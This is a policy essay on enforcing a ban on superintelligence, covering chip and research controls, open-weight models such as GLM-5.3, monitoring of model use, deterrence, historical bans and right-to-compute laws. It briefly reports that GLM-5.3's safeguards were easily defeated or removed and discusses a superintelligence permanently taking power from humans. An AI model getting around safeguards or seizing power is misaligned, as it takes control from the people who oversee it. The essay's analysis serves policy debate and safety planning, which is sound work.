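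Scher also recommends rewarding informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A volunteer group may have no money to pay a penalty, so a government would have to fund some of the rewards itself.

The chance of a report depends heavily on the size of the project. If each of n members independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

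1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If each member of a team independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 99 percent for a company team of 500, 18 percent for 20 volunteers and 3 percent for three friends. A person working alone has no colleagues to report him. The 1 percent figure is invented, and members of a small group who trust one another would probably be even less likely to talk. An absence of reports would therefore be weak evidence that small groups were obeying the ban.

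Inspectors could also review the code for training runs at declared data centres and reject any run that used an unknown method. A group that had secretly found a better method could then scale it up only on hidden chips, which would make the discovery less useful even if the group was never caught. For this reason among others, Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for a research ban. They would matter even more if AI could do the research, because a secret project would then need chips but no experts who might reveal it.

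### Why nobody can recall a released model

A research ban can delay discoveries, but a published model is already finished. Once a developer posts the weights, thousands of people may download them, and each can copy, rename or further train the model. The developer can take down the original page but cannot delete the copies people have downloaded. A company that keeps its weights private can close a user's account or withdraw the model.

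Deletion is hard to prove even for a model that nobody has released. Barnett explains that developers normally spread copies of the weights across many chips during training and save many intermediate versions. Someone may have stolen a copy before inspectors arrived, or the developer may have kept one. He calls verified deletion an unsolved problem and considers the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse.

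Anyone with a copy also needs far fewer chips to run the model than the developer needed to train it. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which would occupy 16 H100s for 36 years at half their rated speed. Running it takes about two operations per weight for each token, so a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, or a fortieth of a second on the same chips. Moving data in and out of memory makes real answers slower, but the difference is still enormous.

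In practice, the minimum hardware needed to run a model depends on how much memory the model takes up. The largest open models barely fit on 16 H100s, so the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unsupervised could run them. A model with eight billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes of memory and fits on one gaming graphics card.

### Open-weight models in late 2026

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai), is the leading open-weight model in recent tests of hacking ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that it performs about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. In simulations by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though it still trailed the leading models,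 according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Anthropic had restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview five months earlier because the model could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3 also has strong abilities of this kind, and that simple techniques defeated its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. They work at Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but US government testers called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far.

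The five months helped defenders. Those with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano and colleagues note that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too.

American companies already rely on Chinese open models for ordinary work. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second House committee published an investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) adds that Chinese models help Airbnb with about 80,000 exchanges a day with its guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one of them would take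 six months.

Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no commercial agreement with them. An enforcer can trace chips through invoices and customs forms, but a free download may leave no such records. Other firms can rename a copy and build it into their own products, so customers may not know which model they are using. The House Homeland Security Committee compares the problem to that of Chinese telecoms equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace, but expects models to be much harder to trace.

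The committee also warns that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. Barry's estimate suggests that the gap is still about six months. The committee has a stronger case for doubting that the gap offers much safety, since users can remove the safeguards from GLM-5.3 with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

One of the investigation's recommendations would help enforce a ban, and another would make enforcement harder. A list of the AI models inside each product, which Smalley says the lawmakers call an "AI bill of materials", would help an enforcer find out who was running which models. But the lawmakers also want the United States to build competitive open-weight models, which would put more capable weights into circulation. An earlier article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash*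 (2026), quoted industry experts who called the inquiry political and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The warning about costs is plausible, since price is one of the main reasons companies chose these models.

### Acting before a release or policing use afterwards

Today's open models have not made a ban on superintelligence pointless. A model that can break into computers cannot necessarily build a better AI, and in Epoch AI's October experiment even leading closed models failed to match a method that human researchers had invented. Barnett worries about models that could substantially help to develop a catastrophic successor, or that someone could modify to do so. If open models trail closed ones by six or seven months in AI research, as they do in hacking, governments would have about half a year between the first closed model with that ability and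 the first that anyone could download.

To act in time, governments would have to prevent the training of such a model, or at least secure its weights. They would also have to test other models before release, and try retraining them, because a cheap modification might make a harmless model dangerous. As Scher notes, testers cannot yet determine the full extent of what a model could do, so a cautious authority would block some harmless releases.

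A few developers would bear most of this burden. Ordinary users could keep the models they had already downloaded and keep using online services, but they would lose access to newer free models, and companies like DoorDash would lose a cheap supplier. An American rule could not stop Zhipu from publishing in China. The House Homeland Security Committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such limits would help a ban even if China imposed them for commercial reasons.

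After a dangerous model is released, the authorities would have to watch everyone whose hardware could run it. Barnett describes two ways to do this. Monitors could look for forbidden work, such as AI research or the design of biological weapons, or chips could be restricted to running approved models.

The first method requires software that examines what people ask and what the model answers. Many AI companies already screen for some dangerous requests, and Scher thinks they could fairly easily screen for AI research requests too. Proving to outside inspectors that the screening covered everything would be much harder, and users could disguise their requests. People running models at home would also have to accept monitoring on their own computers.

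Approved lists would be especially awkward for hobbyists who fine-tune models on their own documents. Each change creates a new model that is not on the list, so they would need permission for every version or a general exemption that violators could also use. Their chips would have to identify each model and block any that were not approved. Scher compares this to digital rights management, the software locks that publishers put on films and music, and says those locks have a poor track record.

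Policing the use of models could still prevent some harm even if it didn't catch everyone who misused them. If serious harm required thousands of copies of a large model running at once, supervising big data centres would prevent much of it, since 16 H100s can hold only one copy of a one-terabyte model. Supervision would do little to stop a model that could spend years improving AI methods on a small cluster, and Barnett concludes that never training such models would cost far less than policing their use.

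He also wants governments to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers now and encourage these buyers to rent computing from cloud companies. Most people would still have access to powerful machines, and the authorities would have fewer scattered chips to find later. But hobbyists and small firms would find it harder to run a model on hardware they alone control.

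## Deterring and punishing violators

Controls on chips and research make violations harder, but some people will still try, so the law also needs penalties. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, describes the latter as legal action to dissolve a company, cancel its charter and permanently end its business.

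According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the penalties would also apply to anyone who broke the bill's temporary pause on advanced AI, which covers systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Renting enough H100s for a run of that size costs about $11 million, so a well-funded start-up could commit a serious crime by training an ordinary chatbot. Cappelletti reports that the 20-year maximum would apply only "in some cases".

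A similar bill in Britain would create new offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in Parliament. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that such bills very rarely become law without government support.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Casar said that 20 years was also the penalty for "building a nuclear weapon" without authorisation, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. In fact, under the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, anyone who builds or tries to build an atomic weapon faces at least 25 years in prison and possibly life, with a fine of up to $2 million. The same law sets a maximum of ten years for lesser offences, such as running a reactor without a licence, unless the offender meant to harm the United States or help a foreign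 nation.

Until 2004, the ten-year maximum also applied to people who built a weapon without either of those aims. No private group is known to have built a nuclear weapon before or after Congress raised the penalty, so the length of the sentence is probably not what prevents this.

The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions governing atomic weapons* applies only to people who "knowingly" take part, whereas the Sanders–Casar bill also punishes reckless violations, according to Reason. In American criminal law, a reckless person usually knows of a serious and unjustified risk and takes it anyway. The bill also forbids developing, deploying, possessing or funding a system that shows even one of the bill's six warning signs. Its sentences are shorter than those in nuclear law, but it covers far more people, possibly including investors and companies that have downloaded a capable open-weight model.

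The nuclear statute also covers Americans who commit the offence abroad. A ban on superintelligence would need a similar rule, or a researcher could avoid prison by doing the work in another country.

### Why the chance of being caught matters more

Economists often describe deterrence as a calculation. A person who would gain B from a crime and lose L if punished commits it when

B > q × L,

where q is the chance of punishment. By this rule, a 1 percent chance of 20 years in prison is a weaker threat than a 50 percent chance of one year, because the expected sentences are about ten weeks and six months. The rule also implies that doubling the sentence deters as well as doubling the chance of punishment.

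Evidence from real crimes contradicts that last implication. *Deterrence*, Nagin's review of the research, concludes that the chance of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. In Florida, courts punish people much more harshly once they turn 18, but a careful study of criminal records found almost no drop in offending at that age. In a national survey, young men who reached adulthood thought their chance of going to jail for stealing a car had risen by 5.2 percentage points, but they did not report committing noticeably fewer crimes.

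California's "three strikes" law deterred some crime. Arrest rates were about 20 percent lower among people whose next serious conviction could bring 25 years or more than among similar people with one fewer conviction. But the cost of those sentences probably far exceeded the benefit. By contrast, a randomised trial found that people who owed court fines were much more likely to pay when threatened with imminent jail time, even a short stay. Nagin infers that lengthening a short sentence can deter crime, while lengthening an already long one does little or nothing. Raising the Sanders–Casar maximum from 20 years to the nuclear minimum of 25 would therefore probably add very little deterrence.

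Most of this research concerns street crime, and it may not fully apply to AI companies. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) says that severe penalties fail partly because criminals know little about them. A large AI company's lawyers would know them exactly. Its engineers also have well-paid careers to lose. Nagin notes that a person can lose friends, status and work after an arrest, whatever the court decides, and that these losses may be worse than the legal punishment. A moderate chance of arrest might therefore deter a professional engineer more than it would a teenage car thief.

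People also respond to the risk they perceive, which often differs greatly from the real risk, according to a review of deterrence research (NSI, 2024). An authority that was excellent at finding hidden clusters would deter few people if it kept its successes secret, but publishing the details would help others avoid detection. Tax agencies face the same problem, and they usually publicise convictions without revealing how they choose whom to audit.

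A very severe penalty can even make punishment less certain. In 2002, a federal jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice, and the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, when almost nothing was left of the firm. A prosecutor might hesitate to dissolve an AI company whose models run in hospitals and banks, and the company's managers would know that. Smaller penalties that officials could impose routinely, such as cutting off the power to a data centre for a month, might deter them more.

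Dissolving a company also leaves its chips and model weights behind, and a liquidator normally sells valuable assets to the highest bidder. A law that dissolved AI companies would need to let the government seize the weights before a liquidator could sell them.

### When nobody can undo the harm

Punishing a violator would not help if a superintelligence had permanently taken power from humans. A court could not undo the harm, as it can by making a thief return stolen money, and deterring other developers would be pointless. Even if the system obeyed its builder, the builder might be too powerful to arrest. A violator who expects either outcome has no reason to fear punishment after succeeding.

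Suppose that the police would eventually identify 95 percent of violators but would catch only 40 percent before they finished their model. The 95 percent chance of eventually being identified would deter someone considering ordinary fraud, but a violator who expects success to put him beyond the reach of the law would be deterred only by the 40 percent chance of being caught before he finishes. Investigations that take years would therefore do almost nothing to deter him.

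The law therefore has to punish early steps, such as hiding chips from the register or starting a large training run without a licence. These offences are easier to prove than an attempt to build a superintelligence, and police can arrest people while the model is still harmless. But most offenders will have had no dangerous aim, so long sentences would often be unjust.

Graded penalties would help deter violations. If a company faced the same punishment for slightly exceeding a limit as for building a superintelligence, it would have nothing more to lose once it had crossed the limit. A laboratory that discovered a forbidden ability in its newest model would also have a strong reason to hide it if reporting it meant being dissolved. Under American antitrust law, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess can escape prosecution. A similar promise to the first laboratory or employee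 to report a dangerous project might bring more such projects to light than the threat of another ten years in prison.

### Profit, conviction and ignorance

People would break a ban for different reasons, and the threat of prison would deter some more than others. The deterrence formula best fits those who want money. An established company with customers, buildings and shareholders has a lot to lose, and it cannot easily sell an illegal product to the public without being noticed.

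A small company has less to lose. Suppose that a start-up worth $5 million believes it has a 10 percent chance of secretly building a model worth $1 billion, and a 90 percent chance of being caught and dissolved. Its expected gain is

0.1 × $1,000 million − 0.9 × $5 million ≈ $96 million.

Violating the ban looks like an excellent gamble to a company's owners, even though the company will almost certainly be caught, because they can't lose more than the company is worth if it is dissolved. To deter violations, the law has to threaten founders and investors personally. The Sanders–Casar bill does this with prison sentences, and its rule against funding a forbidden system would apply to investors.

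Some people would want to build superintelligence because they think it is right. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an essay against the Future of Life Institute's statement, calls giving birth to "superintelligent mind children" humanity's "cosmic destiny and duty". The essay does not suggest breaking any law, and most people who share its view would presumably obey a ban. But someone who believed that a superintelligence would cure every disease might accept 20 years in prison, and a longer sentence would hardly deter him. To stop him, officials would have to deny him the chips, persuade him that he was wrong, or arrest him before he built it.

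There may be few believers so committed that punishment cannot deter them. The Niskanen Center's *Certainty as a foundation for justice* argues that reliable punishment deters most potential offenders, which leaves the police free to concentrate on the rest. That is the best hope for dealing with committed believers, but if too many other people violated the ban, nobody would be free to look for the believers.

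Others would violate the ban without knowing it. A hobbyist might fine-tune a downloaded model and accidentally give it a forbidden ability. The threat of prison cannot deter her, because she doesn't know it applies to her. Clear notices from the sites that distribute models would do more to stop her, and so would a cloud company's refusal to start an unlicensed run. If she ignored a written warning, a prosecutor could reasonably call her reckless. Without such steps, a ban could become what the criminologist Mark Kleiman called "random draconianism", which the Niskanen Center describes as harsh punishment for whoever happens to get caught, however little danger they pose.

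### Alcohol and encryption

The United States banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933. Illegal sales leave no official figures, so economists have estimated alcohol consumption from its effects. Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, used records of deaths, mental illness and crime. They found that consumption fell at first to about 30 percent of its earlier level, but rose to 60 or 70 percent of that level within several years. It changed little just after repeal, and returned to roughly its old level over the following decade.

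Other estimates suggest that Prohibition achieved less. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* cites an estimate by the economist Clark Warburton that purchases of alcohol fell by about 20 percent between 1911–14 and 1927–30. It adds that drinking had been declining since 1910 and reached its lowest point during the depression of 1921, so the ban cannot explain all of the early drop. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, estimate that national Prohibition reduced deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking can cause, by 10 to 20 percent. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, found an even smaller effect and thought that the ban might have increased drinking.

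Miron suggested that alcohol prices may not have risen much during Prohibition, because bootleggers who were already hiding from the police could also avoid taxes and regulations at little extra cost. In 1929, Congress raised the maximum sentence for a first offence of making or selling alcohol from six months to five years. The country repealed the ban four years later. *From Prohibition to Regulation* describes massive and open violation of the ban, with alcohol readily available in most of the country.

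A law that reduces drinking by a fifth may save many lives, but a ban that stopped a fifth of superintelligence projects would be nearly useless if its supporters are right about the danger. A superintelligence ban would have one advantage over Prohibition, because people can make alcohol at home but can't make an H100 there. More worryingly, Prohibition had its greatest effect in the first few years, before illegal suppliers had organised, and drinking then recovered. A ban on AI might also look most successful at the start, while better methods and smuggling networks were still developing.

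Encryption software requires no physical materials. In the early 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition and generally let companies export mass-market programs only if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a researcher in France broke one by searching for eight days with borrowed computers. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many values, far too many to search this way.

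The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators pursued him for about three years, then dropped the case without charging him. Volunteers legally exported a later version as printed books, which the rules did not cover, and scanned more than 6,000 pages back into a computer in Europe. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000. By then, some courts had questioned whether it could restrict published code.

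The controls still influenced large companies. Netscape and Microsoft supplied foreign customers with weakened versions of their browsers for years, because they had products to sell and could not hide from the government. A ban on AI might likewise restrain companies but not volunteers. Encryption software is a good guide to what happens after someone publishes a model's weights, since anyone can copy either one, but it is a poor guide to training, because a programmer needed only one personal computer to write PGP.

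### Guns, babies and nerve gas

In May 2013, an American group called Defense Distributed published plans for a 3D-printed plastic pistol. People downloaded the plans about 100,000 times in two days, before the State Department demanded their removal. By then copies had spread to other sites.

American police asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 privately made guns in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. Most were built from kits of parts rather than 3D-printed, and better reporting probably explains some of the increase. The figures show how quickly a homemade weapon can spread once the tools become cheap and convenient, but they don't measure defiance of a complete ban, because federal law lets most Americans make a gun for their own use.

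Japan has much stricter gun laws. In 2014 its police arrested Yoshitomo Imura, a college employee who had 3D-printed several guns, and a court sentenced him to two years in prison. He wanted an audience for his argument that people had a right to such weapons, so he posted videos of his work, which made him easy to catch. Someone with the same beliefs who kept quiet would have been much harder to find.

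A printed gun can do far less harm than superintelligence could. Each gun endangers only the people near it, so a country can survive thousands of violations. Criminals in the United States can also usually get a better gun elsewhere, which limits demand for printed ones. A dangerous open-weight model could be copied just as cheaply, but neither its harm nor the demand for it would be limited in these ways.

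Bans on heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way the child can pass on, have not fully held. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited the practice. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000.

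The sentence came more than a year after the twins' birth and could not remove the changes from their DNA. The episode also suggests that colleagues may not report a violation. Several foreign scientists knew of He's plans, and at least one learned of the pregnancy months before the birth. Some objected privately, but none stopped him.

He Jiankui's case is a poor test of criminal deterrence because China had only guidelines against the procedure in 2018. It made the procedure a specific crime in 2021, punishable by up to seven years in prison. He also seems to have expected fame rather than arrest. No other birth of a gene-edited child became public in the following six years, which suggests that the scandal discouraged imitators. But an edited child looks like any other, so a doctor who didn't want recognition could have repeated the experiment unnoticed. Demand is also weak, since few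 parents need the procedure to have a healthy baby. He left prison in 2022 and returned to gene-editing research.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that had money and scientists and wanted to kill people, built a plant to manufacture the nerve gas sarin. Its members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing more than a dozen and injuring thousands. Japan had long before joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbids chemical weapons in war, but it had no specific law against making sarin until the month after the subway attack. Murder already carried the death penalty, but this did not deter the group's members, 13 of whom Japan eventually executed.

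Neighbours complained of strange smells, and by late 1994 police had found traces of sarin in soil near Aum Shinrikyo's compound. They planned a raid for 22 March 1995, but the group's leaders expected one and attacked the Tokyo subway two days earlier, hoping to disrupt the raid. An AI project that learned of a coming inspection might similarly rush to finish its model or publish the weights, so inspectors would need to act as soon as they had enough evidence.

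Private chemical attacks have remained rare even though many chemists have the necessary training and some of the ingredients have ordinary industrial uses. The main reason is that very few people want to commit one. A ban on superintelligence could not rely on this, because more people would want to build it.

### Five features of an enforceable ban

The table compares these bans on the features that seem to have mattered most. The entry on tolerable failures for superintelligence follows the view of the ban's supporters, and the last row assumes a thousandfold fall in the cost of training. The ratings are rough judgements.

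| Ban | Inputs | Capable people | Demand | Visibility | Tolerable failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | Common and cheap | Millions | Very strong | Low for home brewing, high for bars | Very many |
| Encryption exports | A copy of a file | Millions, once someone has written the program | Strong | Very low | Many |
| 3D-printed guns | A cheap printer and plastic | Very many | Moderate | Low until someone fires one | Many |
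| Heritable gene editing | Laboratory supplies and a fertility clinic | Probably thousands | Weak | Low unless someone talks | A few |
| Private chemical weapons | Industrial chemicals and a workshop or plant | Many chemists | Very weak | Moderate during production | Very few |
| Superintelligence, now | Perhaps 100,000 rare chips | A few large companies | Very strong | High | None |
| Superintelligence, if costs fall | Perhaps 100 chips | Possibly thousands of groups | Very strong | Low | None |

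The inputs to superintelligence currently make a ban on it easier to enforce than the other bans in the table, because a developer needs $3 billion worth of chips, far more than a bootlegger or rogue doctor had to spend. If that cost fell a thousandfold, $3 million worth would be enough, and the project would be cheaper and easier to hide than Aum Shinrikyo's chemical plant. Both rows could be too pessimistic, because superintelligence may need far more computation than today's frontier models.

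Chips would get cheaper faster than the number of capable people grew, unless AI could replace scarce researchers. If someone published a superintelligence, the situation would be closer to the table's entry for encryption than to either of the last two rows.

Demand is the hardest feature for a government to change. Companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and a system that could do any intellectual work would be worth more than any illegal drink. But some of that demand is for useful services that existing models can provide, and most proposals for a ban would leave those models available. Drinkers during Prohibition had no legal substitute nearly as good as whisky. Executives whose company can already automate much of its office work legally may not risk prison for a better system.

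None of these five bans had to suppress something in very strong demand without a single failure. Governments have controlled things that many people wanted when occasional violations did little damage, and they have kept private groups away from a few extremely dangerous things that hardly anyone wanted. The record of these bans would be much more encouraging if a few breaches of a superintelligence ban were acceptable.

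### "Only outlaws will have it"

A Mindplex essay argues, as opponents of gun control do about guns, that if superintelligence is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it. It predicts that a Western ban would send research to China, to secretive states such as North Korea, and to criminals working with leaked code. Law-abiding laboratories would have stopped, it says, so nobody would have a "good" superintelligence to defend against a bad one.

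The argument is strongest against a ban in one country. Chinese companies are only months behind American ones, and the threat of an American prison sentence would not deter researchers in Beijing. The argument is also strong once the weights of a capable model have leaked, because a criminal can then skip the expensive training. Prohibition supports it too, since the ban closed legal breweries and their customers turned to gangsters.

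The objection is weaker when criminals have to start from nothing. Gangsters could make their own whisky, but drug cartels can't make advanced AI chips. Illegal builders depend on factories, research papers and open models that legal companies provide, and a ban would cut off much of that supply. The comparison with guns also assumes that the weapon already exists. If nobody has built a superintelligence, there is not yet a bad one to defend against, and building a good one first helps only if its makers know how to control it. Mindplex is hopeful that they will, while supporters of a ban think nobody knows how.

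The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that governments restrict technology all the time. It cites American states, which require a licence even to cut hair, and uranium enrichment, which no private company may do without government oversight, however useful the energy would be. The hairdressing example proves little, since licensing a trade is much easier than abolishing one and an unlicensed haircut does little harm. Uranium is a far better precedent because enrichment requires scarce materials and large, specialised plants, much as frontier training requires scarce chips and large data centres.

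Aum Shinrikyo sought both sarin and nuclear weapons. In 1993 it bought a remote sheep station in Western Australia, where its members looked for uranium, but it never came close to building a bomb. The group had the same wealth and indifference to the law in both projects, but it could buy the ingredients of sarin and could not obtain enriched uranium.

Smugglers have evaded even the nuclear controls. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, ran a network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea for more than a decade. In 2003, American and allied officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its programme before it had produced a weapon. The officials had time to act because an enrichment plant takes years to build and start up. By contrast, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under eight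 months.

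## Demands for access and the right-to-compute movement

Most people who dislike a ban will obey it while trying to change it by voting, lobbying and suing. If they succeed, it won't matter how well the police can find hidden chips. No ban exists yet, so any account of its opponents is partly a forecast. But several groups already want things that a ban would restrict, and Montana has enacted one of their ideas, a right to compute.

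A ban would give several groups a reason to oppose it. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, found that 46 percent used AI tools at least once a week. Most proposals would let them keep today's tools but deny them the improvements they have come to expect. AI companies have money at stake, and their staff could lose their careers. In the same survey, 52 percent of people who worked in AI supported unrestricted development. People excluded by a ban would also resent it more if they could see a government laboratory or a foreign company continuing the work.

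The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot to lose organise more easily than large groups whose members each gain a little. As an invented example, suppose a ban costs five companies a total of $100 billion a year, and 300 million people each value the extra safety at $1,000 a year. The ban is worth $300 billion a year to the public, three times what it costs the companies. But each company could sensibly spend billions fighting it, while hardly any citizen would spend even $1,000 defending it. However, voters can outweigh money on an issue they care about.

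### Three separate claims

People who demand access to AI may be claiming any of three things. The first is the freedom to own and use computers, including the models stored on them. The second is the freedom to build any AI, however capable. The third is an entitlement to a share of what AI produces, such as new medicines, cheap services or money.

A person can hold one of these views without the others. A gamer with an expensive graphics card may care only about keeping it, and be glad if nobody builds a superintelligence. MIRI's researchers take a similar position, since their draft agreement would let people keep up to 16 H100s. An accelerationist, who wants technology to advance as fast as possible, may demand freedom to build anything but oppose any tax to share the proceeds. Someone who has lost a job to AI may want a share of those proceeds but have no interest in owning chips. Sanders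 wants to ban superintelligence, and in 2025 he proposed a tax on large companies that replace workers with machines.

Sharing the benefits of AI is more popular than banning it. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,000 adults, who could choose more than one policy. About 40 percent wanted to tax AI companies and data centres and pay the money to all Americans, while 18 percent wanted to ban the use of AI.

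A ban on superintelligence would directly deny people the freedom to build whatever AI they want. It would restrict ownership only of large collections of chips, at least until better methods of building AI forced the limit on computing power low enough to cover home computers. People could still share the benefits of existing AI, but they would forgo any that superintelligence might have added.

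Few people would let the government confiscate their laptop, but it is a mistake to conclude from this that a company may train whatever it likes on 100,000 chips. Supporters of a ban make a similar mistake if they assume that everyone who objects to a chip register wants to build superintelligence.

### Montana's law and its imitators

Montana became the first state to enact a right-to-compute law when its governor signed the bill on 17 April 2025. The bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank, and built on a 2023 law that protected cryptocurrency mining, according to Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader*. The sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, sits on the institute's board. He told the outlet that there had been "a lot of very bad AI legislation" and that he wanted Montana to go the opposite way.

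The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) allows the government to restrict people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes only where the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The wording closely follows strict scrutiny, the test that American courts apply to restrictions on fundamental rights. The Act defines computational resources as any tool, digital or analog, that helps with any form of computation. The definition includes software, algorithms and machine learning, so it would cover a trained AI model.

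The Act lists four compelling interests: risk management for AI-controlled infrastructure, action against fraud, protection from harmful deepfakes, and action against nuisances that data centres cause. Preventing superintelligence isn't among them, but the list is open-ended, and the preamble acknowledges that industry leaders have warned of high risks to public safety. The bill's original title included a requirement for "shutdown capabilities" for AI-controlled infrastructure. Legislators replaced this with a requirement for a risk management policy, which the operator may write after starting to use the system.

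The Act would not obstruct a federal ban, since it covers only state and local government and federal law overrides it. It would barely obstruct a ban by Montana itself, because the Act is an ordinary statute, which the legislature can override by passing another. It also protects only lawful purposes, so it would not cover training a superintelligence once a new law made that a crime. In practice, the Act mostly restrains state agencies, counties and towns.

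The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a nonprofit that drafts model bills for state lawmakers, has adapted Montana's text for other states. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* omits the section that requires a policy for AI-controlled infrastructure, but still lists such policies as a compelling interest. The bill is one of seven model proposals in a toolkit for states that ALEC released in March, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026).

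A similar bill in New Hampshire passed the House easily but failed in the Senate. HB 1124, the New Hampshire General Court's *Relative to the right to compute* (2026), would have based the right on privacy as well as on property and free expression. A House committee backed it 15–0, and the House passed it by voice vote on 11 March. According to the General Court's docket, the Senate's judiciary committee voted 5–0 to refer it to interim study, and the Senate agreed on 14 May. Citizens Count's *Protect right to own and use computing resources* (2026) confirms that the bill did not become law. In the second year of New Hampshire's session, interim study usually ends a bill, so its supporters would have to start again.

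A constitutional amendment would be much stronger, because the legislature could not override it with an ordinary law. New Hampshire lawmakers have introduced one, CACR 6. Palmetto Promise's *Montana Leads the Way on Digital Liberty* reports that Representative Keith Ammon, one of the amendment's sponsors, compares the right to compute to press freedom and the right to bear arms.

The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* (HB 392) is broader than Montana's Act in one respect, because it would protect the "development" and "deployment" of computational resources as well as their use and possession. It therefore comes closer to a freedom to build AI, although it too covers only lawful activity. A House committee approved an amended version on 10 June 2026. The full House had not passed it by August, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392*. The bill will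 lapse if the legislature does not pass it before the two-year session ends at the close of 2026.

Lawmakers have considered similar bills in South Carolina, South Dakota and Idaho, where the proposal died in committee.

### Whom the bills protect

Business groups and free-market organisations provide most of the support. FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* lists testimony from 12 people, including the two sponsors. Eight supported the bill, among them representatives of the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute. Three were neutral, and the only opponent was from an environmental group, the Alliance for the Great Lakes.

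Americans for Prosperity's *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026) praises the right to compute because it makes the government prove that it has a legitimate interest in regulating computation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute says that innovators would be "innocent until proven guilty". The MIRI draft agreement's presumption about unauthorised training runs instead puts the burden of proof on the developer.

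Critics suspect that the bills protect the owners of data centres more than individuals. A right to compute would be useful to a company that faces a hostile county board. Gizmodo's *Right to compute laws are spreading across the US as electricity bills skyrocket* calls it convenient that the bills have appeared just as large corporations race to build data centres. Other legislation has become less favourable to data centres. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) reports that a man who tracks data centre bills for an environmental justice group counted 473 in the 2026 legislatures. About 11 percent would have created or increased incentives for data centres, down from 32 percent in his count a year earlier.

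The Ohio text supports the critics. It restrains towns and state agencies but explicitly exempts the General Assembly, so it would not protect residents from the body most able to outlaw their computers. But it would give a data-centre company an argument against a local permit rule. Some supporters also advertise the benefit to industry. According to the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding computational liberty in America*, states that send a "pro‑innovation signal" will compete better for data-centre projects and jobs.

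The backers can reply that the laws protect every owner, whatever the size of the machine, and that it is individuals who can't afford lobbyists. Many in the movement want computing power spread among more people, which would not suit the largest cloud companies. Montana also lets local governments act against data centres that cause a nuisance. States sometimes restrict ordinary computers too. In 2021, Dell stopped shipping some gaming PCs to California and five other states because of energy-efficiency rules. Under a law like Montana's, a state agency might have had to meet a much higher standard to justify such a rule.

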